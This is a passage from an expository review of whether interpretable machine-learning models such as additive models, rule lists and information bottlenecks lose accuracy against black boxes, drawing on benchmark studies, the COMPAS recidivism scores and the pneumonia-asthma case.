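The conclusion depends heavily on the closeness assumption. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour, that neighbour must be nearly as accurate, however many other good models exist. A larger Rashomon set only guarantees that there are more of these simple models.

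Exclusive-or shows how the argument can fail. When the data include ten irrelevant features, a huge number of complex models are almost equally accurate, because each can depend slightly on those features. None of these models is close to an additive model, so the theorem doesn't apply. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend testing indirectly for a large Rashomon set by running several kinds of algorithm, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The test seems sensible, though if logistic regression does well, the analyst may already have a simple model.

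### How noise favours simple models

Why would Rashomon sets be large in practice? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose an explanation that starts with randomness in the outcomes:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Count a mistake as 1 and a correct prediction as 0. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26% of the time and the variance is 0.19.
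2. Higher variance makes training results a less reliable guide to new cases. The relevant part of their bound grows with the square root of the variance, here by almost half.
3. Analysts notice this when they test models on data they had set aside, and they switch to a simpler class.
4. Accurate models make up a larger share of a simpler class, so an even simpler model may also do well.

Their evidence varies from step to step. They prove step 1 for several kinds of noise. They prove step 4 for decision trees on yes-or-no features, assuming among other things that every leaf of an accurate tree is right clearly more often than it is wrong. They also observed the step 4 pattern on 19 data sets. In a separate experiment on 12 data sets, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, and the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. They say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is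 supported mostly by experiments.

Noise doesn't remove interactions, however. Without noise, an unrestricted model gets exclusive-or right every time, and an additive score gets it right 75% of the time. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, their accuracies fall to 80% and 65%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, but with enough data an analyst would still see it and have no reason to switch to the additive score. The argument for simple models therefore depends on the amount of noise relative to the amount of data.

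Semenova and colleagues also reject the premise that black-box models are likely to be more accurate in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Their theory gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist in these fields, but it can't guarantee that one exists for a particular data set.

Rudin limits the claim in a similar way. Recognising objects is not a noisy problem, because a photograph of a chair always has the same correct label, so the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Her example of a noisy problem is predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. She also requires that the simpler class can represent the more complex one sufficiently well, a condition that additive models fail on exclusive-or.

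Two papers from June 2026 show that researchers still disagree about whether making a model interpretable must reduce its *expressivity*, the range of functions it can approximate. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a fundamental loss of expressivity. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claims that interpretability is compatible with full expressivity and that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design".

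The disagreement is partly about what interpretability means. If it means having no interactions between inputs, an interpretable model is certain to be less expressive, because no additive model can reproduce x₁x₂. Barbiero derives different constraints from a set of symmetries and reports that language models with these constraints matched equivalent opaque ones, but this result doesn't show that additive models can do the same. However, lower expressivity reduces accuracy only if the data contain patterns that the restricted model can't express.

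### How hard a model is to explain

Another branch of theory concerns how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question about models in the first class belongs to a strictly easier class of computational problems.

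One such question is how to find the smallest *sufficient reason*, the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are. The sleep apnoea score screens a patient positive above 1 point, and the invented 64-year-old woman with a BMI of 34 and no hypertension scores 0. Changing her sex could add 6 points, hypertension 4 and a higher BMI 2, while her age already gives the maximum. If nothing is fixed, her score could reach 12. Fixing her sex lowers this limit to 6, then fixing her hypertension status lowers it to 2, and then fixing her BMI lowers it to 0. Those three features are a sufficient reason for her negative result, whatever her age.

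This procedure fixes the most influential features first. It works for any additive model if we can find the highest and lowest points of each feature's curve. In an unrestricted model, the effect of fixing one feature depends on the others, so a computer may have to check an enormous number of combinations.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows which questions are easy to answer for which additive models. In the table, "fast" means an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, and "hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it in every case, unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong. *Shapley values* divide a prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when we learn that feature's value, taken over all the orders in which we could learn the values.

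| Question | Additive, few possible values per feature | Additive, networks or boosted trees on continuous features | Unrestricted networks or tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| Fewest features whose change could reverse the result | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values, predicting a quantity | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values, predicting yes or no | Hard, but fast if the coefficients are small whole numbers | Hard | Hard |
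| Whether a feature can ever change a yes-or-no result | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The results in the middle column are for the worst case, where a large network can produce a curve with far more peaks than a plot would show, so plotting the curve may not reveal its highest point. Spline curves avoid this problem, and the first three questions can be answered quickly for them even with continuous features. Explainable boosting machines usually divide each feature into ranges before training, which puts them in the easier column.

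Bassan and colleagues leave pair terms to future work. Adding these terms would probably make the computation harder, because finding the highest total of many overlapping pair terms is NP-hard in general. These results measure only computational effort. A person would struggle to read an additive model with 1,000 curves, even though a computer can query it easily.

The distributed information bottleneck uses an unrestricted network to make predictions, so it belongs in the last column. Compression can still make its predictions easy to check. If training reduces the hour, the season and the working day to 12 combinations, as in the earlier example, a computer can list all 12 predictions.

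### What an information limit loses first

The distributed information bottleneck can represent any interaction, but it penalizes the model for the information it uses, and a pure interaction needs more information than a main effect for the same gain. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are fair coin tosses coded 0 and 1, and the outcome is their exclusive-or. Each encoder sends its bit through a channel that flips it 10% of the time.

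H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. Each message carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, so the two together carry 1.06. The exclusive-or of the messages is wrong when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. So the messages give 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits about the outcome.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise. The last column covers the opposite case, where the two features are identical and the outcome equals either of them.

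| Bits flipped | Information in | Out, exclusive-or | Out, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.096 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.057 |

As the noise rises from 10% to 30%, the information going in falls by a factor of 4.5, but the information about the exclusive-or falls by a factor of 17. When the messages are very noisy, the information about the exclusive-or is about 0.35 times the square of the information going in, so halving the information going in cuts it to a quarter. Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a standard result in information theory, implies that no other compression of two independent fair bits gives more information about their exclusive-or for the same amount of information about each bit.

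This is why Murphy and Bassett's model kept its one bit about the striped images until β = 1 but dropped the checkerboard, an exclusive-or of two bits, at β = 0.5. For a pure interaction among k fair bits, the limit is 1/k. If one part of an outcome depends on a main effect and an equally informative part depends on an exclusive-or, a model with a budget of 1 bit will therefore use only the main effect.

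The strength of an effect also matters, because a model can drop a weak main effect before a strong interaction. For example, if an outcome agrees with x₁ only 80% of the time, the model stops using x₁ at β = 0.36, before it would stop using a noiseless exclusive-or.

We can also compare the two restrictions on y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, again with values of ±1 and squared error. If each channel flips a proportion q of the values, the best prediction recovers (1 − 2q)² of the variance of each main effect but only (1 − 2q)⁴ of the variance of the interaction. At q = 0.1, these proportions are 64% and 41%. The additive model receives both features exactly, which takes 2 bits, but can't represent the interaction. The last column below gives the budget at which the information-restricted model matches the additive model's accuracy.

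| Function | Variance the additive model explains | Budget for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 89% | 1.65 bits |
| c = 1 | 67% | 1.25 bits |
| c = 2 | 33% | 0.80 bits |
| x₁x₂ only | 0% | Any budget above zero |

Without an interaction, the information-restricted model needs the full 2 bits to match the additive model's accuracy. When the interaction has twice the variance of the two main effects combined (c = 2), the information-restricted model is more accurate than the additive model with less than half that information.

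Unlike with an exclusive-or, a model with duplicate features can use only one copy without losing accuracy under either restriction. Sending two exact copies through the bottleneck uses 2 bits but supplies only 1, so a model with a large budget has a clear incentive to drop one, though the data don't determine which. With a small budget, dropping a copy saves almost nothing. At 30% noise, two weak messages use 0.24 bits in total and supply 0.22, while a single message could supply the same 0.22 bits using 0.22. The model may then spread its information over both copies, making each look less important than it is.

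The information limit therefore doesn't restrict the model's form, but a tight budget still affects which interactions the model uses. For example, the 2-bit Bikeshare model may have ignored the working day because it was useful only in combination with more detailed information about the hour, so an analyst should check models with larger budgets before discarding a feature.

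## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

On real data nobody knows the true function, so we can't calculate what a restriction costs. Researchers instead train restricted and unrestricted models on the same records and compare their errors on cases they had set aside. Murphy and Bassett did this for both kinds of restriction on Bikeshare and four other data sets:

- Wine has 12 features, and the models predict a quality rating.
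- Microsoft has 136 features, and the models predict how relevant a web page is to a search.
- MIMIC-II has 17 measurements of intensive care patients, and the models predict who will die.
- MIMIC-III is a similar hospital data set with 57 features.

NODE is a neural network made of layers of soft decision trees and can combine features freely. NODE-GAM is its additive version, and NODE-GA²M adds terms for pairs of features. The other three methods are a neural additive model, LassoNet (which drops whole features and combines the rest freely), and the distributed information bottleneck. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last two.

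| | Interactions allowed | Bikeshare (root-mean-square error) | Wine (root-mean-square error) | Microsoft (mean squared error) | MIMIC-II (AUROC, %) | MIMIC-III (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | None | 99.9 | 0.71 | 0.5908 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| NODE-GAM | None | 100.7 | 0.71 | 0.5821 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| NODE-GA²M | Pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 0.5618 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| LassoNet | Any | 46.0 | 0.68 | 0.5667 | 83.4 | 79.4 |
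| NODE | Any | 36.2 | 0.64 | 0.5570 | 84.3 | 82.8 |
| Distributed information bottleneck | Any | 38.0 | 0.62 | 0.5790 | 84.9 | 80.2 |

### What the additive restriction costs

The three NODE models show the effect of the structural restriction most clearly, because they differ mainly in which interactions they allow. On Bikeshare, their mean squared errors are about 10,140 without interactions, 2,480 with pairs and 1,310 with no limit. Excluding all interactions therefore adds 8,830 to the squared error, and allowing pairs removes 7,660 of that, or 87%. This percentage is only a rough guide to the share of the interaction variance that lies in pairs, because that reading assumes independent features, and season and temperature are clearly dependent.

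The fitting method accounts for little of this loss. Koike's explainable boosting machines had almost the same errors on bike-sharing data, 99.8 without feature pairs and 49.4 with them.

The restriction reduces accuracy much less on the other data sets. On Microsoft, NODE-GAM's squared error is 4.5% above NODE's, and pair terms reduce the excess to 0.9%. On the hospital data, the additive version is 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points of AUROC behind NODE. The pairwise version is slightly ahead of NODE on MIMIC-II and 0.6 points behind on MIMIC-III. An analyst who allows pairs would lose little accuracy on four of these five data sets. The exception is Bikeshare, where higher-order interactions still matter noticeably.

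### Where the bottleneck does well and badly

The distributed information bottleneck has the best score on Wine and MIMIC-II and comes close to NODE on Bikeshare. On MIMIC-II it leads the pairwise model by only 0.3 points, and Murphy and Bassett report an uncertainty of more than a point for both scores.

On Microsoft, the bottleneck beats the two additive models but loses to the pairwise model, LassoNet and NODE. On MIMIC-III, it loses even to the additive models, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. Overfitting is a more likely cause than a lack of expressivity, which can't explain the result because the bottleneck's networks can represent any additive model. Additive models allow no interactions between inputs, so they have fewer ways to fit noise in the 57 hospital measurements. Murphy and Bassett used dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.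 They chose the rate separately for each data set, and for MIMIC-III they settled on 0.5, the highest of the four rates they tried.

Murphy and Bassett call the method's performance "only middling" on several data sets and say they include the scores for completeness. But they also list interpretability without sacrificing accuracy among the method's strengths. That claim fairly describes what the networks can represent, but not their results on MIMIC-III, where NODE scored 2.6 points higher.

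### The budget behind the scores

A distributed bottleneck's error depends on its information budget, so its score means little unless we know the budget. Murphy and Bassett don't state the budget for the scores in the table, but at least on Bikeshare it must have been considerably more than 4 bits. Their other results show that with 4 bits the model predicted about as well as the neural additive model, with an error of roughly 100, whereas its error in the table is 38.0.

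The scores most likely come from early in a training run, when β is close to zero. Murphy and Bassett point out that in this regime the method could in principle match any finely tuned black box. If so, the table compares structurally restricted models with an almost unrestricted network.

The scores therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost under a tight information limit. The easily readable Bikeshare matrices come from the 2-bit model, while most of those at large budgets are nearly diagonal and give a reader very little information. No single model in the paper has both an error of 38.0 and a short description of the information it uses about the hour. With NODE-GA²M, the curves and heat maps come from the same model that scored 49.8, though there may be dozens of them to read.

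A fairer comparison would first fix how much input information the models can use. The paper supports one such comparison, which favours restricting information. The neural additive model receives all 12 Bikeshare features in full, but the bottleneck matched it with 4 bits in total, less information than the hour alone contains. LassoNet also did worse when little information was allowed, since its error on Bikeshare improved only after it included several whole features.

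This advantage depends on the data. On MIMIC-II and MiceProtein, the bottleneck needed information about many features at once to predict well. Even with a small total information budget, a reader of these models may still have to examine many matrices, each showing a faint distinction.

### Sixteen interpretable methods

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, but only among interpretable methods. They used 137 regression data sets and 79 yes-or-no classification data sets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They excluded synthetic data, much of which comes from exact physics equations and would favour methods that search for equations. They scored regression by R², the share of the variance a model explains, and classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

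In regression, explainable boosting machines ranked first. The next group contained three methods:

- *Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits the data.
- *IGANN* is an additive neural network whose curves start as straight lines and bend only where the data require it.
- The third method is a linear regression on powers and products of the features, with a lasso penalty to remove most of them.

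Single decision trees, ordinary linear models and nearest-neighbour prediction ranked last. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression did not differ significantly when the researchers compared scores instead of ranks.

In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order among them.

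These results compare the restrictions with one another. For example, the lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. The comparisons included no random forests, boosted tree ensembles or unrestricted neural networks, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

Across the 79 classification data sets, GOSDT's optimal trees had far fewer nodes than greedy trees, but the greedy trees were slightly more accurate, unlike in the Monk 2 example. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train.

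Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but less well on larger ones. Extra computing time didn't improve its accuracy on a sample of the data sets, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the difference. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, and Billa and colleagues suspect that its bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns, a kind of error that more data can't correct.

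Some restrictions also helped when the test cases differed from the training cases. In one experiment, the researchers left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested the models on that quarter. Decision trees and the regression with products fell in the rankings, while the plain lasso held up better. Explainable boosting machines, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the top three.

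An analyst can sometimes tell in advance which restriction will suit a data set. Billa and colleagues trained random forests to predict the difference in score between two methods from properties of the data, such as its size and how nearly linear it was. The forests were usually informative for regression but rarely for classification, so someone predicting a yes-or-no outcome has to fit several models and compare them.

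### Additive models beside black boxes

For a comparison with less restricted models, Billa and colleagues refer to *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on additive models. They call it strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In that study, explainable boosting machines and IGANN were among the additive models that best combined the two.

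A different way of scoring interpretability could put different models on the list. Billa and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that Kruschel and colleagues' criteria gave decision trees a low rating.

In Zhao and Welsch's experiments with FlagGAM, XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, had an AUROC 0.011 higher than an additive explainable boosting machine on diabetes data and 0.023 higher on German credit records. These gaps are about the same size as those on the MIMIC data, and all four data sets have yes-or-no outcomes.

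### Predicting who will be arrested again

The best-known argument that simple models can match complicated ones concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret. Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS, their program for optimal rule lists, to the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

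1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both correct and false alarms on the Broward County data.

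In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) report a similar comparison on the same records. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of defendants, and a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%. A more flexible classifier, which had seven features and could use interactions, was correct for 65.2%. Neither the extra features nor the interactions improved accuracy, as one would expect if the outcome is mostly noise given the model's inputs.

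Dressel and Farid described the COMPAS score as a model with up to 137 inputs. The company behind COMPAS objected that the risk score uses only six, and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses defendants' needs. If so, the experiment compared two simple formulas, and provides less evidence about complex models than people often assume. The objection doesn't weaken Rudin's complaint about secrecy, because a court that relies on a hidden formula can't check it, even if it has only six inputs.

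The comparison also somewhat favours the local models, because they were trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS is a general product for use in many places. All of these models predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so two models that predict arrests equally well may differ in how well they predict crime. Bao and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn against treating such data as an ordinary benchmark for this kind of reason.

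### Explaining the black box instead

A small loss of accuracy may still matter to a hospital or a bank, which could keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much such explanations convey. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real data sets, and then tried to rebuild each model's predictions from its explanation:

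1. Get a curve for each feature from the explanation method. Some methods produce curves directly. Others produce a separate number for each feature in each case, and the researchers average these numbers over cases with similar values of the feature.
2. For a new case, read the height of each curve at that case's value.
3. Add the heights and a constant, and compare the total with the black box's prediction or with the real outcome.

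The procedure fits only the constant, so a learning algorithm can't make an uninformative explanation look accurate. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve. For SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, the R² between the rebuilt and actual predictions fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

The next table shows how well each approach predicted outcomes on the eight classification data sets. *Partial dependence* is the average prediction after setting one feature to the same value in every case. *Accumulated local effects* add up the changes in the prediction over many narrow ranges of a feature. LIME fits a small linear model around each case.

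| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves, added up | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves, added up | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects, added up | 0.870 |
| LIME curves, added up | 0.845 |

The additive model's predictions are 0.017 less accurate than the black box's. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that interpretability does reduce accuracy here, and that their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid explaining black boxes. They suggest that an organisation could keep the black box's accuracy, and that its explanations would still convey nearly as much about the outcome as an additive model does.

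However, even if SHAP's curves convey as much about the outcome as an additive model's curves, they only partly explain the black box's predictions. Their R² of 0.798, averaged over all 13 data sets, means that they leave about a fifth of the variance in those predictions unexplained. An additive model's curves account for its predictions exactly. If a bank rejects a loan application because of an interaction in a black box, the curves may not reveal this to the applicant, whereas an additive model could not have used that interaction.

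Selbæk and Hammer's own theory leads to much the same conclusion. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. This summary misses only interactions. Explaining a black box with separate curves therefore leaves out the same patterns as fitting an additive model, but the black box still uses those patterns to make predictions. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their accuracy figures can't settle questions such as whether people can audit or contest a decision.

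Correlated features complicate the choice between SHAP and partial dependence. In simulations with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the proof implies. On the real data, SHAP's R² was 0.096 higher. Like the H-statistic, partial dependence averages over combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur, and the researchers suspect that smooth models like neural networks give badly scaled predictions for those combinations.

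The accuracy gap of 0.017 is also an imperfect measure of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. It may overstate the loss because the additive model had no pair terms, and adding them recovered most of the loss on Murphy and Bassett's data sets. But it may also understate the loss, since 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and an analyst would normally choose the best one. The published margins of about 0.004 reflect only random splits of the data, and the researchers say that the variation between data sets is substantially larger.

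### How averages and tuning affect the results

Averages over many data sets can hide the few on which a restriction greatly reduces accuracy. On Murphy and Bassett's three regression data sets, the neural additive model's mean squared error was 1.06, 1.23 and 7.6 times NODE's. The median ratio, 1.23, suggests a modest loss, but the 7.6 came from bike-sharing data, so the median would be a poor guide for a city planning its bike stations with an additive model.

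Researchers sometimes remove extreme cases from their comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer dropped a data set because partial dependence described one support vector machine so poorly that the result dominated every average. They explain the decision and concede that it removed the clearest real example of a failure their theory predicts. That example may be more useful than the average to someone choosing a method for a single data set.

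Tuning can also change how the methods rank. The developers of IGANN found that it could outperform explainable boosting machines on data from the Penn collection, while Billa and colleagues found the reverse. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the boosting machines no interactions.

Murphy and Bassett's table has similar inconsistencies. They copied NODE's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the model. They tuned LassoNet for good performance across its whole series of models, from one using all the features to one using none, which may not give the best single model. They changed the size of the neural additive model's networks because the default version ran out of memory. They chose most of the bottleneck's settings through unstructured exploration, then searched 12 combinations of the remaining two. None of this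 is unusual, but differences of a point or less in the table deserve little weight.

None of these comparisons measured whether anyone understood the models. Billa and colleagues counted coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, but declined to compare interpretability across model families because no accepted scale exists. Selbæk and Hammer warn that an explanation spread over forty features could do well on their test but still be useless in practice.

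Measuring an explanation by how few features it relies on can reward mistakes. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to explanations, or shuffled them, and checked whether standard quality measures rated the originals better. Two measures that reward concentration on a few features did so only about a third of the time, worse than guessing. Noise tends to exaggerate an arbitrary feature, so the damaged explanation can look simpler than the accurate one.

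## Whether the readable part is right: circuits, hospital records and simulated glass

*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the curves of an additive model describe exactly how it computes its predictions. The curves can still be wrong about the bike rentals or patients being modeled. It is easiest to check what a person reads off a model when the workings of the modeled system are already known.

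### A circuit with ten inputs

In their 2022 paper on complex systems, Murphy and Bassett used a Boolean circuit in which AND, OR and exclusive-or gates combine ten binary inputs into one output. They trained the distributed information bottleneck on all 1,024 input combinations, without giving it the wiring diagram, and raised β until no information passed.

The inputs dropped out in an order that fits the wiring. Inputs 4 and 5 dropped out first. A later model used only inputs 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and input 3, which passes through the fewest gates to the output, lasted longest. Input 10 feeds an exclusive-or gate, where one input is normally useless without the other, but here input 10 carries some information by itself because the gate's other input is 1 more often than 0. If that other input were 1 three quarters of the time, the gate's output would be the opposite of input 10 three quarters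 of the time, so input 10 alone would give 0.19 bits about the gate's output.

Ten inputs form only 1,023 subsets, including 45 pairs, so Murphy and Bassett could calculate how much information each subset gives about the output. According to the 2022 paper, every subset that the bottleneck used was the most informative of its size. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, a 2024 journal article by Murphy and Bassett, reports that one run identified "a majority of the most informative subsets".

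Both statements can be true, because the first is about the subsets the method chose and the second is about how many of the best ones it found. When the method drops inputs 4 and 5 together, it goes from ten inputs to eight and never picks out a best set of nine. The two papers also used different networks and training schedules, so their results may differ slightly. An analyst can expect a single run to find good subsets, but not a complete list of the best ones.

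The circuit is also an easy test because its inputs are independent and equally common, its output has no noise, and the network was trained on every possible case. None of this is true of hospital records.

The 2024 paper also compares the bottleneck with two familiar methods on six smaller circuits, with three to six inputs each. Logistic regression, which can't represent exclusive-or, captured less than 0.2 bits of information about the output in four of the six circuits. It did best on a circuit with only one exclusive-or among its four gates, where it captured 0.75 bits and was right 94% of the time. Its coefficients still picked out at least one of the most informative inputs in four of the circuits.

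Murphy and Bassett calculated Shapley values from the complete table of inputs and outputs, and these ranked the inputs in the same order as the bottleneck in all six circuits. The bottleneck therefore adds nothing here for someone who wants only a ranking, but it does show how the information has to be combined. Suppose one circuit outputs the exclusive-or of three inputs (1 if an odd number of them are 1) and another outputs their majority vote. By symmetry, each input has a Shapley value of a third of a bit in both circuits, even though a single input on its own gives some information about the majority vote and none about the exclusive-or.

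| Inputs known | Bits about the exclusive-or | Bits about the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

A three-input circuit in the 2024 paper contains only exclusive-or gates, and the bottleneck's predictions for it improved slowly until the model had substantial information about all three inputs. Murphy and Bassett also noticed that circuits with a part in common produced the same pattern of information curves, but they could see the wiring diagrams. A reader with only the curves would have a hint about which inputs interact but would still have to guess the gates.

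### Equally accurate curves that disagree

To test additive models in a similar way, researchers need data whose true curves they know. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, made such data from real records:

1. Fit an additive model to a real data set, such as the intensive care records in MIMIC-II.
2. Keep the patients' features, but replace their outcomes with new ones generated by the fitted model. That model's curves are now the truth.
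3. Fit other additive models to the new data, and measure how far their curves are from the true ones.

They did this with five kinds of generating model on six data sets. Each fitting method tended to do best when the true curves came from a model of its own kind. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, for example, splines recovered it well, while boosted trees added a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

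Those false steps cast doubt on one of the paper's findings. With the real outcomes, an explainable boosting machine showed dips in the risk of death near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively once blood pressure passes these thresholds. That is plausible, but boosted trees also put steps at two of these three pressures when the outcomes contained none. An analyst would need the hospital's treatment protocols to be confident in the explanation.

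Another step in the same data has a better-supported explanation. The boosting machine showed a sharp drop in risk where the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, equals 332. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop is real in the data, but it comes from these unmeasured patients rather than from any effect of lung function. A spline couldn't bend sharply enough to show the drop and distorted the curve from 300 to 600, which made the risk for patients in that range look too low.

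No method was best at recovering the true curves for all five generating models. Chang and colleagues scored each method from 0 (the worst) to 100 (the best) and took its lowest score across the five models. Averaged over the six data sets, these lowest scores were 54 for a method that favours flat stretches with occasional jumps, 52 for boosted trees limited to one split each, 38 for explainable boosting machines and 35 for splines. Splines were also the most likely to rank higher for accuracy than for the correctness of their curves.

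On real data, the differences in accuracy were too small to show which curves to believe. The four best additive methods had average AUROCs between 86.4% and 86.6% on ten data sets. On the COMPAS records of arrests in Florida, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, and a sparse version of the boosting machine showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while the method that favours flat stretches showed no effect. The AUROCs of these three models were between 74.2% and 74.5%, with an uncertainty of more than a point each.

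The sparse version differs from the usual boosting machine only in that, at each step, it improves the curve that reduces the error most instead of taking the features in rotation. Stronger features correlated with race therefore absorb its effect, and someone who looked only at the curve for race could conclude that biased data were fair. Chang and colleagues recommend the usual version for finding bias because it spreads effects over more features, though they don't claim that it is causally right. The sparse version can also predict worse for small groups. On census data about income, its loss was 5% higher than the usual version's overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

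Newer work has found that refitting with the same method can produce different models. Siems and colleagues' neural additive models of California housing differed in how they represented correlated features when only the random starting point changed, and conditionally additive models sometimes used different conditions from one refit to the next.

Two curves in the same model can also contradict each other, as the temperature and apparent temperature curves did in Murphy and Bassett's neural additive models of Bikeshare. Refitting the model could help show whether missing interactions or concurvity is the cause. If removing one of the two temperatures makes the other's curve sensible and hardly increases the error, concurvity is the likely cause. If the contradiction disappears when we keep both and add pair terms, missing interactions are more likely. Until then, it's safer to add the two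 curves together at combinations of temperatures that really occur than to read either one alone.

### The asthma patients

The best-known practical case for readable models began with a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, as about 10% do. In a talk on the project, the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) said the plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with a pairwise additive model trained on the records of 14,199 patients. In this model, having asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

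In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

High accuracy didn't reveal this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The pattern could have gone unnoticed in a black box, but with the additive model a doctor could see that asthma had a negative contribution and recognize this as medically absurd. Caruana says in the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, that patterns like this one had kept earlier complex models from being deployed, and that a readable model lets people recognize and remove them. Readability didn't reduce accuracy here either. On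 a pneumonia data set of the same size, Chang and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.3% for an additive explainable boosting machine and 84.5% for a random forest.

The model could not show why asthma appeared to be protective. People found the explanation by looking into how hospitals treat these patients. The model also could not supply the correct risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the usual repair with an editing tool, which sets asthma's contribution to zero so that patients with asthma get an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their true risk may be above average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of other patients die, and that 6% of patients with asthma die in intensive care but 20% would die at home. The edit raises the prediction from 6% to 10%, which is still half their risk at home.

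Another possible repair is to add the treatment as a feature. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) expects that a retrained model would then probably show asthma raising the risk. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that including such a feature may not be enough, because a treatment can be part of how a condition affects the outcome. Another, practical obstacle is that the doctor deciding whether to admit a patient doesn't yet know what treatment the patient will receive.

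If all the patients with asthma received aggressive care, as Murdoch and colleagues recount, the records can't show how such patients fare without it. An additive model would still estimate their risk without treatment by adding the effect of asthma among treated patients to the effect of going without treatment among patients who don't have asthma. This estimate assumes that asthma and treatment don't interact, which the data can't test.

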